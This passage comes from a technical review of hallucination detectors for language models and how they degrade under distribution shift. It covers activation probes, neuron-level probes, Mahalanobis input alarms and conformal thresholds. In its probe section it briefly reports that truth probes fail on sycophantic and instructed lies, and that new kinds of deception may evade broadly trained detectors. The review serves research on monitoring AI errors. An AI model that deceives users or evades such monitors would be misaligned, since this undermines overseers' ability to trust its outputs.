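The rule's score follows from the counts. The published results imply that the test set has 150 answers for each task, and that 123 descriptions, 52 question answers and 51 summaries contain a fabrication. The rule catches 123 of the 226 fabricated answers (54%) and raises false alarms on 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12%). For a detector that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is

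(1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71

The table compares the rule with three detectors that use internal signals. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on activations. The last column gives the AUROC of detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth when they are tested on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | Descriptions | Question answers | Summaries | All of RAGTruth | SQuAD |
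|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag every description | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

All the detectors scored higher on the whole collection than on any single task. This can happen because the overall AUROC also compares fabricated descriptions with faithful summaries, and a detector can rank these pairs correctly from the task alone. On the descriptions alone, ReDeEP did worse than guessing.

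The activations make the shortcut easy to use. The prompts for restaurant descriptions contain structured data in JSON format, and a linear probe on Llama-2's last layer identified these prompts with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The gap between the other detectors' overall and single-task scores suggests that they benefit from the format, although the probe's result doesn't prove that they rely on it.

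The logistic probe's fall from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD therefore has two causes, the unfamiliar data and the loss of the shortcut. A fairer baseline is 0.69, the probe's score on RAGTruth's question answers and also the score of a separate probe trained and tested on SQuAD. Even from that baseline, the shift removed nearly all of the probe's ability to detect errors. In the reverse test, a probe trained on SQuAD did no better, scoring 0.45 on RAGTruth as a whole and 0.51 on its question answers.

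The two datasets also differ in what counts as an error. People marked unsupported passages in RAGTruth, while a language model judged the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A probe might have transferred better if both datasets had defined errors the same way.

Methods that need no labeled training examples can have the same problem. ReDeEP's settings still have to suit the data. On Dolly, another set of document-based answers, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a simple rule like theirs and testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that SAPLMA seemed to detect true statements but failed when the statements contained "not".

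### Probes on individual neurons

Some researchers look for individual neurons, the units inside a layer, that signal fabrication. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of certain neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, and called them H-neurons. They identified these neurons using trivia questions and tested them on similar questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether hallucination neurons (H-neurons) generalize across six domains, using five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by its activation times the size of its output weights, then trained a logistic probe for each domain with a penalty that sets most of the probe's weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero probe weights were that domain's H-neurons. The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same domain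 and 0.563 when they came from different ones.

The "other domains" column below is the average for the five probes trained elsewhere, calculated from the published results.

| Domain | What the model has to do | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General | Answer trivia questions | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Legal | Identify the holding of a court case | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Financial | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | 0.81 | 0.57 |
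| Science | Answer school science questions | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Moral | Judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Code | Find security flaws | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different H-neurons, but in their study the task changes along with the subject. Calling a neutral sentence about a company "positive" is a classification error, which is quite different from inventing a birthday. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a probe trained on general trivia would work on legal trivia, for example. The weak results for code do not explain the gap, because the averages without code are 0.82 and 0.59.

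Some probes had AUROCs far below 0.5 in a new domain. One trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgments, so it tended to give correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi see this as a sign that the same neurons play opposite roles in the two domains. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detects the answer "yes". This would work in a task where the model's errors are mostly wrong "yes" answers, but backfire in one where "yes" is usually right.

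Chance may also play a part, because some test sets were very small. The test set for Llama's moral judgments had only 26 answers. With 13 right and 13 wrong, a detector guessing at random would often score anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73.

The lists of neurons also vary when the domain stays the same. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a probe on one domain with different random starting values, any two of the resulting lists shared, on average, about 47% of the neurons that appeared in either. Switching off the H-neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Vaddi and Vaddi therefore describe the neurons as markers of hallucination rather than its cause.

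### Comparing probe directions

If all fabrications left the same trace in the activations, probes trained on different datasets should point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets and found a similarity above 0.7 between the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both contain general factual questions. Most other pairs were below 0.5. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions but not between these and biology or mathematics.

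They call the directions nearly orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, not 90. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found directions closer to orthogonal. They defined the direction more simply, as the average activations for wrong answers minus the average for right ones. Across three datasets, the cosine was about 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. This is still above chance, since two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine below 0.02 in absolute value.

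Cosine similarity can also be misleading, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out. It gives every dimension the same weight, although activations hardly vary in most of them. Ying and colleagues instead weight each dimension by how much the test data vary:

similarity = *θ*₁ᵀΣ*θ*₂ / √(*θ*₁ᵀΣ*θ*₁ × *θ*₂ᵀΣ*θ*₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes would score most answers alike.

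This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred in the study, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the close fit is not very surprising. If one probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly always right, another probe that agrees with it must do well too. The measure also can't be used to predict failure in a new domain, because computing it requires a probe trained on labeled answers from that domain.

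### Evidence for a more general signal

DRIFT provides the best evidence that a detector can work on new datasets. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a small neural network on one of four question datasets and tested it on the others. The detector reads the activations for the whole question. It always used layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, so they did not choose the layer to suit the test data. Most AUROCs on the other datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer.

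These scores cannot come from a shortcut like the one in RAGTruth, because each test used questions from a single dataset. However, a detector that uses only the question gives every answer to it the same score, so it predicts whether the model is likely to be right but cannot distinguish a correct answer from an invented one. The results on declining risky questions are also hard to interpret, because the paper reports Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA as 85.7% in one place and 56.7% in another.

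DRIFT may also miss many confident fabrications. Bhatnagar and colleagues say it detects cases in which the model is uncertain but answers anyway. They do not expect it to catch reasoning errors or errors learned from false training data. Detectors based on activations also got worse in the surname experiment by Wang and colleagues, so a probe may miss the same recurring errors that repeated sampling misses.

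Ying and colleagues, working mainly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, collected true and false statements of five kinds, including definitions, scientific facts and statements about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

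They also scored about 0.55 on a test where the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as a lie because it went against the instruction. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which makes sense if it learned to detect factual truth with the labels reversed.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them. Their logic is sound, because a failed transfer shows only that one probe did not work. But the joint probe was trained on other examples from each domain, so its success does not show that it would work on a new domain.

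One probe can also cover several domains that have no signal in common. Suppose trivia errors raise only the first of three activations, and arithmetic errors raise only the second. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) detects only the trivia errors, and one with weights (0, 1, 0) detects only the arithmetic errors. Training on both domains gives weights of roughly (1, 1, 0), which detect both kinds of error. This joint probe would still miss all errors on legal questions if they raised only the third activation.

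Azizian and colleagues found signs of this pattern. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven probes, each trained on a single dataset. When they left one dataset out of training and tested on it, performance dropped substantially, and more complex probes did not help. However, six training datasets may be too few for a probe to transfer well. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who trained on more than 40 datasets and reported robust transfer.

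Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be a combination of narrower ones. In a test on a smaller Llama model, shifting activations along most single-domain directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while shifting them along the general direction made correct answers slightly less likely. They also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

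### How large a shift each study tested

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the shifts. The table compares a typical AUROC on familiar data with one after the shift.

| Study | What changes in the test | Familiar data | After the shift |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, question and answer | A different set of questions | 0.87–0.94 | mostly 0.75–0.93 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | The subject and the task | 0.78 | 0.56 |
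| Ying and colleagues | Sycophantic lies instead of plain statements | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, logistic probe | The tasks, the source texts and the labeling | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Lee and colleagues, pilot test | The model's own answers instead of prewritten ones | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The shifts in DRIFT were mostly small. Three of its four datasets consist of short factual questions that the model answers from memory, and GPT-4o labeled all the answers in the same way. Azizian and colleagues used the same Qwen model and also found good transfer between TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The fourth dataset in DRIFT, MMLU-Pro, is a multiple-choice exam in 14 academic and professional subjects. This shift is larger, and the results give some reason to expect transfer beyond trivia.

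The last row shows an easily overlooked change, from text the model reads to text it writes. Many probe studies give the model prewritten right and wrong answers and record its activations as it reads them. This keeps the comparison controlled, but in use the probe has to classify text that the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues tested this change in a small pilot with 817 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe scored 0.94 on prewritten answers, but the direction derived from those answers scored 0.48 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing.

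This problem may also affect the Truthfulness Spectrum results, since the five kinds of statements were prewritten. Those statements were mostly about facts a large model can be expected to have learned. When a model invents an obscure person's birthday, it may never have learned the right date, and a direction that separates true from false statements about learned facts might not detect the invented one.

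The rows of the table use different models and different kinds of labels, so they can't be compared precisely. They do suggest that a developer should ask how closely the test data behind a published AUROC resembles the intended use. A detector tested on new trivia questions may well work on other trivia questions, but that result is weak evidence that it will work for a legal assistant that summarizes contracts.

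### Scores that need no training

Some methods calculate a score directly from the activations and so avoid learning the habits of a training set. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three such scores. One of them, the hidden score, measures how widely the activations for the tokens of a text are spread out:

HS = (1/*m*) log det(*HH*ᵀ)

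Here *H* is a table with one row of activations for each of the *m* tokens. Fabrications tend to have a higher score. Matrix entropy is another measure of the spread, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

The team gave Llama 3.1-8B prewritten answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list. Some answers were wrong by a chosen amount. For the smallest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.51 on counting, but only 0.56 on the three subjects combined.

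Combining tasks raised the scores on RAGTruth but lowered them here, because typical hidden scores differ so much between subjects. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 2 in multiplication, but 11 and 12 in history. The score ranks the answers perfectly within each subject, but the wrong multiplication answer scores below the right history answer. When the subjects are combined, one of the four pairs of right and wrong answers is therefore in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. A single alarm threshold would either flag every history answer or miss every multiplication error.

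To remove these differences, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with altered copies of itself. If the answer is 2,438, the copies say 2,433, 2,436, 2,437, 2,439, 2,440 and 2,443. The normalized score is

*f*\* = (*f* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *f* is the original answer's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, whatever the subject. With this change, the AUROC for the smallest errors in the combined set rose to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy and 0.89 for the attention score.

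Aligning the subjects can't explain the whole gain, because 0.96 is higher than the original hidden score in any single subject. The comparison also adds information. For example, if an answer is wrong by 1, one of the six copies contains the correct number, and the model's activations may differ between the right number and the wrong one. The method therefore works somewhat like asking the model which of several answers fits best.

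That also limits where the method can be used. Every answer in the test was a whole number in a fixed sentence, so the team knew where the answer was and how to change it. An invented citation has no obvious alternatives to substitute, so the result could depend heavily on which titles the developer tried. The six copies also require six extra passes through the model, although these take less computation than generating six new answers.

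### Moving to a new model

A probe still runs on a new set of questions, though its scores may become unreliable. Replacing the language model has a more basic effect, because the activations themselves differ. The weights of a probe for Qwen2.5-7B do not fit Llama-2 7B, which has 4,096 activations per token instead of 3,584. Lee and colleagues also found that the best layer varied, from 14 for Llama to 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen.

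An updated model may be riskier in practice, because the old probe still runs and produces scores that look normal. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, training separate probes for each. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four kinds of ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Post-training had changed how the signals relate to one another, so a developer cannot assume that the old probe still suits the new version.

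Training a new probe is quick once the labels exist. Lee and colleagues fitted theirs in seconds, and in their tests ordinary logistic regression worked better than a simplified alternative with about 500 or more labeled examples. Labeling 500 trivia answers is easy because the correct answers are known, but someone may have to check each legal or medical answer against the sources. Users of commercial models usually can't train a probe because most providers don't give them access to the activations.

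## Recognizing unfamiliar inputs and resetting the alarm threshold

Most of the detectors described so far become less reliable when inputs differ from the data used to build them. An input alarm detects such inputs by comparing each new input with the training data. If the difference is too large, the system refuses to answer or passes the case to a person. Another remedy is to keep the detector but move its threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays at the level the developer chose.

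### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An input alarm represents each input as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and measures how far this vector lies from those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a summarization model trained on BBC news articles. When given CNN articles, the model sometimes produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

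To get the vector *z* for an article, they averaged the activations in the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. They did this for 10,000 training articles and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the results, with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a new article is then

MD(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the training articles vary little. Suppose each vector has two uncorrelated numbers, with means of 0 and variances of 100 and 1. An article at (10, 0) has a distance of 10²/100 = 1, while one at (0, 10) has a distance of 10²/1 = 100.

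The team also fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 general web texts and subtracted an article's distance to it from the article's distance to the BBC articles. This relative distance is positive if the article is closer to ordinary web text than to the BBC articles. The same calculation works for the vector of the summary the model writes.

The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar texts from BBC articles. It does not show how well a score detects fabrications.

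| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Distance of the input | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Relative distance of the input | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing at identifying the CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, because the model's confidence tended to be higher on them than on the familiar BBC articles. A system that monitored only confidence would therefore have missed this shift.

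Detection based on vectors can also miss a shift. In a test on English-French translation, the relative distance of the input had an AUROC of only 0.39 for legal texts, which share many words with the training data. The model translated these texts well, so failing to flag them did little harm.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The legal texts show that an unfamiliar source does not always lead to a bad output. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and the model fabricates in 5% of its answers to familiar inputs and 30% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. An alarm that recognizes every unfamiliar input would give these results:

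| | Faithful answer | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input, no alarm | 855 rightly accepted | 45 missed |
| Unfamiliar input, alarm | 70 false alarms | 30 caught |

The alarm has a perfect AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it catches only 30 of the 75 fabrications, and 70 of its 100 alarms are for faithful answers. Its AUROC for detecting fabrications is (1 + 0.40 − 0.08)/2 = 0.66.

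The 45 missed cases could include questions about obscure papers, which read like questions about famous ones. The answer's embedding may not help either. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the angles between text embeddings do not separate correct answers from factual errors that stay within the right conceptual frame, such as a wrong date in an answer about a birthday. The paper also warns that most benchmarks get their false answers by prompting a model to write them. A detector may then score well by recognizing traces of the prompt in those answers.

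Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found in *RAINPROOF* that some input alarms rejected inputs that the model handled well and kept others that it handled badly, which made the system's overall performance worse. Their own method uses only the model's next-token probabilities. It averages these over the whole output and looks for the most similar average in a set of familiar examples.

Darrin and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 80% of familiar inputs pass. This requires no unfamiliar examples, which is realistic because developers rarely know in advance what users will send. But the system may refuse up to one in five familiar inputs, even without distribution shift.

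### Combining distance with confidence

A system that refuses every unfamiliar input also withholds good answers. Ren and colleagues therefore propose selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and withholds only those it predicts to be worst. They asked people to rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated.

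Perplexity had a *τ* of 0.26 on BBC articles but only 0.07 on chat conversations. The relative distance of the summary had the opposite weakness. Its *τ* was 0.05 on BBC articles alone and 0.39 on all four sources together. To combine them, the team converted each score to a percentile rank and added the two:

combined score = percentile of perplexity + percentile of distance

A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets a combined score of 110, while one at the 60th and 30th gets 90, so the system withholds the first one sooner. The combined score had a *τ* of 0.42 on all the sources, compared with 0.30 for perplexity alone, and did almost as well as perplexity on BBC articles. As the team withheld more summaries, those of Reddit stories and chat conversations went first. Nearly all the summaries of CNN, Daily Mail and BBC articles remained until about 30%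 of the total had been withheld.

Some of this gain may come from a shortcut like the one in RAGTruth. The four sources differed in average quality, so a score can do well by tracking the source. The distance was almost useless within the BBC articles. Withholding summaries from the worst sources still helps, but it does not identify a bad summary of a familiar article. A separate model that checks each summary against its article did better there, with a *τ* of 0.34. The ratings also measure overall quality, so they do not show how many withheld summaries contained fabrications.

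### Applying the idea to each token

Measuring distance from the training data is harder for current language models, because many developers keep the data secret and the datasets are too large to process. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, avoid this problem by treating every next-token prediction as a classification problem. An image classifier has to choose one of its known classes even for an animal absent from its training data, and earlier researchers developed methods for detecting such forced choices. Liu and colleagues apply two of these methods to the choice of each token.

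The better one in most of their tests, fDBD, measures how far the activations *z* in the last layer would have to move before another token overtook the most probable one:

distance = |(*w*₁ − *w*₂)·*z* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)| / ‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖

Here *w*₁ and *b*₁ are the output weights and constant for the most probable token, and *w*₂ and *b*₂ are the same for the alternative. For example, let the weights be (2, 0) and (0, 2), with constants of zero. Activations of (3, 1) give logits of 6 and 2 and a distance of 4/2.83 = 1.41. Activations of (2.1, 1.9) give logits of 4.2 and 3.8 and a distance of 0.14, so a small change in the activations would be enough to produce a different token.

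The method scales these distances by the size of the activations, measured from a neutral point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. It then averages the results over the alternatives and over the whole answer. A low average suggests a fabrication. The neutral point stands in for the average of the training data and is computed from the model's weights, so the calculation needs no training examples.

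The team tested the method on questions that require reasoning. CSQA covers common sense, while GSM8K and AQuA cover mathematics. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Method | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | fDBD | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
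| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fDBD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

fDBD had the highest score in every column and added only about 2% to the time per token. The comparison is somewhat hard on semantic entropy, which had three samples per question instead of the ten in the *Nature* study. Comparing samples is also difficult when a correct solution can take many routes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on sets such as TriviaQA, where an answer often has only a few tokens.

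The method comes from research on unfamiliar inputs, but it would probably give a safe score to a falsehood the model had learned well. Liu and colleagues call the approach robust to distribution shift because it requires no training. However, each AUROC in the table covers a single set of questions, so the results don't show whether one threshold would work for all three sets.

### Choosing a threshold with a known false-alarm rate

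Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold for any detector score. It guarantees an error rate if new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

Take 99 outputs that people have checked and found faithful, and rank their scores from lowest to highest. To allow 10% false alarms, set the alarm above the 90th score. If the next output is also faithful and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It triggers the alarm only if it takes one of the top ten, so it has at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. For *n* outputs and an accepted false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the score at rank

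*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 outputs that the developer might have collected. For a particular set, the actual rate usually lies between about 5% and 17%. With 999 outputs, the range narrows to 8% to 12%.

This threshold limits false alarms but not misses. If fabrications score just like faithful outputs, about 90% of them will pass. To limit misses, the developer needs to collect 99 known fabrications and flag every output that scores at least as high as the 10th-lowest of them. On average, the system will then miss the next fabrication from the same source at most 10% of the time. If the threshold from the faithful outputs is 0.7 and the one from the fabrications is 0.4, the system could flag outputs above 0.7, accept those below 0.4 and send the rest to a person.

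Both guarantees still hold when the share of fabrications changes, although precision changes, as in the earlier base-rate example. They can fail when the scores change, as when adding 0.1 to every score caused false alarms in the earlier example. No threshold chosen from old cases can be safe against every shift, because the old cases may contain no information about the new ones.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

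A reference set of faithful outputs can also be part of the score itself. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start from the entropy at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Unlike semantic entropy, this requires only one answer. They pool the entropies of all tokens in the faithful answers and define *F*(*h*) as the share of these tokens with an entropy of *h* or less. The score for a new answer is

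CES = √(*F*(mean entropy) × *F*(highest entropy))

If an answer's tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, the mean is 0.6 and the highest is 1.5. If 80% of the reference tokens are at or below 0.6 and 95% are at or below 1.5, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. The highest value matters because entropy may be low for every word in a sentence except the invented name or date. The method is a hypothesis test that assumes the answer is faithful and rejects this assumption if the score exceeds a threshold.

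Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. The two models in the table below show how little the reference set improves on plain average entropy. Each AUROC is an average over the eight question sets, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Average token entropy | Calibrated Entropy Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.660 | 0.665 |
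| GPT-4o-mini | 0.674 | 0.678 |

These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the team used the same 500 answers to build the reference and to test the score. Each combination of model and questions also had its own reference, so the comparison does not show what happens after a shift. In the table, the reference includes all 500 answers, but restricting it to the faithful ones barely changed the results.

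The length of an answer can also affect the score. The method assumes that the entropies of different tokens are independent. If they are, the highest entropy in a faithful answer of five tokens exceeds the reference's 95th percentile 23% of the time, compared with 92% for 50 tokens. Users who start asking for longer answers could therefore cause more false alarms. A developer could avoid this by applying the conformal method to the scores of complete answers of the new length.

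Villani and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, the false-alarm rate falls exponentially as answers get longer, but the guarantee can be weak for short ones. Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an answer of 50 tokens and a threshold parameter 0.5 nats above the average entropy of faithful tokens. The upper bound is then

exp(−2 × 50 × 0.5² / (ln 128,000)²) ≈ 0.83

A bound of 83% has no practical use, although the real rate may be far lower. If the entropy covers only the 20 most probable tokens, the same calculation gives about 6%. Like other scores based on uncertainty, this one can miss false statements that the model learned from its training data, as Villani and colleagues acknowledge.

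### Guarantees for whole answers

Long answers mix true and false claims, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use conformal prediction to decide which claims to delete. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests it under distribution shift. A checker gives each claim a higher score the more likely it seems to be true. In an answer with true claims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a false one at 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 is just high enough to remove the false claim. The developer finds the lowest threshold that works for each of 99 fact-checked answers, ranks these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If the next answer comes from the same source, deleting every claim that scores at or below this threshold leaves it free of false claims at least 90% of the time.

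Chen and colleagues set the threshold with 50 labeled examples from GPT-4, then applied it to answers from small open models, where the guarantee no longer held. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was significant on mathematics problems. Some checkers still met the target by deleting many true claims along with the false ones, but they did not meet it consistently with other models. Small shortfalls may be due to chance, since a threshold based on 50 examples can produce a rate anywhere from about 81% to 97% when the target is 90%.

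In another test, the team replaced some true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further factuality fell below the target. This happens because the guarantee covers the whole answer, so a single false claim that passes makes the answer fail. If each false claim has a 5% chance of passing, an answer with one fails 5% of the time, and an answer with four fails 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of the time.

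The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small language models and four datasets. After choosing the threshold, the researchers changed either the temperature or the quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Tests with unchanged settings substantially overstated how reliable the models were after the change. A company that switches to a cheaper, compressed version of its model should check the threshold again.

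### Giving more weight to relevant old cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer may be able to reuse the old cases. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) weight each case by the ratio

*r*(*x*) = frequency of input *x* in the new setting / frequency in the old setting

Suppose 90% of a system's faithful outputs previously answered trivia questions and 10% legal ones, and the split is now even. The developer has 99 checked faithful outputs from the old setting.

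| | Trivia | Legal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old share | 90% | 10% |
| New share | 50% | 50% |
| Weight per output | 0.56 | 5 |
| Checked outputs | 90 | 9 |
| Total weight | 50 | 45 |

Suppose also that the legal answers, though faithful, all score higher than the trivia answers. The old threshold, the 90th score, is then the highest trivia score. It would flag all the faithful legal answers, which make up half of all faithful outputs in the new setting.

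The weighted method adds the weights from the lowest score upward and places the threshold where the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new output's weight, as if that output had an infinitely high score. For a new legal question, the trivia answers contribute 50, the legal answers 45 and the new answer 5, for a total of 100. The trivia answers and the eight lowest-scoring legal answers add up to 90, so the threshold moves up to the 98th-lowest score. A new legal answer exceeds it 20% of the time and a trivia answer never does, so the average is the intended 10%, but users with legal questions get false alarms at twice that rate.

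The weights also make the sample less informative. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². In the example it is about 36, so the 99 outputs carry roughly as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

The method fails if the old data contain no legal questions, because it then has no relevant scores to weight. The new output receives nearly all the weight, so the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm never sounds. This technically satisfies the guarantee on false alarms but misses every fabrication.

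The method also assumes that the link between inputs and errors has stayed the same. Changing the temperature breaks this assumption. The questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not move, although the scores have changed.

In practice, nobody knows the exact ratio for a piece of text, so Lin and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones using their embeddings. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an old question an 80% chance of being new, that question's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This requires a batch of questions from the new setting but no answers to them. To stop an unusual question from pushing the threshold to infinity, they replace its weight with the largest weight among the old questions. The guarantee is then only approximate, and the error depends on how much the scores differ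 between the settings.

Tests of this method used multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, with the threshold chosen on one subject and used on another, for 272 pairs. The system returned a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. With the standard method, all 16 open models fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Weighting raised the median rate at which the set included the right answer for every model, and it helped most where the standard method had failed worst. It did so by returning somewhat larger sets, which made the guarantee more reliable without making the models more accurate. Some pairs still fell below 90%, and free-form answers would require a different score.

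### Recalibrating on new cases

The most direct repair is to check a sample of outputs from the new setting and use it to reset the threshold. This requires no assumption about what has changed, but the setting must stay the same afterwards. With a small sample, the limit on the average false-alarm rate still holds, but the actual rate is less predictable. For example, if the sample contains 19 faithful outputs and the threshold is set at the 18th-lowest of their scores, the false-alarm rate is at most 10% on average but could easily be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

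Limiting misses takes more work because it requires examples of fabrications, which may be rare. If 5% of the outputs are fabricated, a developer has to check about 1,980 of them to find 99 fabrications. Checking only the outputs that the detector flags would be quicker, but it would leave out the fabrications that the detector misses, which would make the threshold too high.

A new threshold cannot make a weak detector better. When Chen and colleagues planted false claims in the calibration answers as well as the test answers, factuality returned to the target if the share of planted claims was high enough. But the checkers could not tell the planted claims from true ones, so meeting the target required deleting nearly every claim. Many more answers came back empty, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual.

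## What human readers catch

When an input alarm flags a doubtful case, a person often has to decide whether the output is sound. This is usually a radiologist if the output is a scan, while text may be checked by the user or by a specialist who reviews a draft. How much these readers catch depends heavily on what they can compare the output with.

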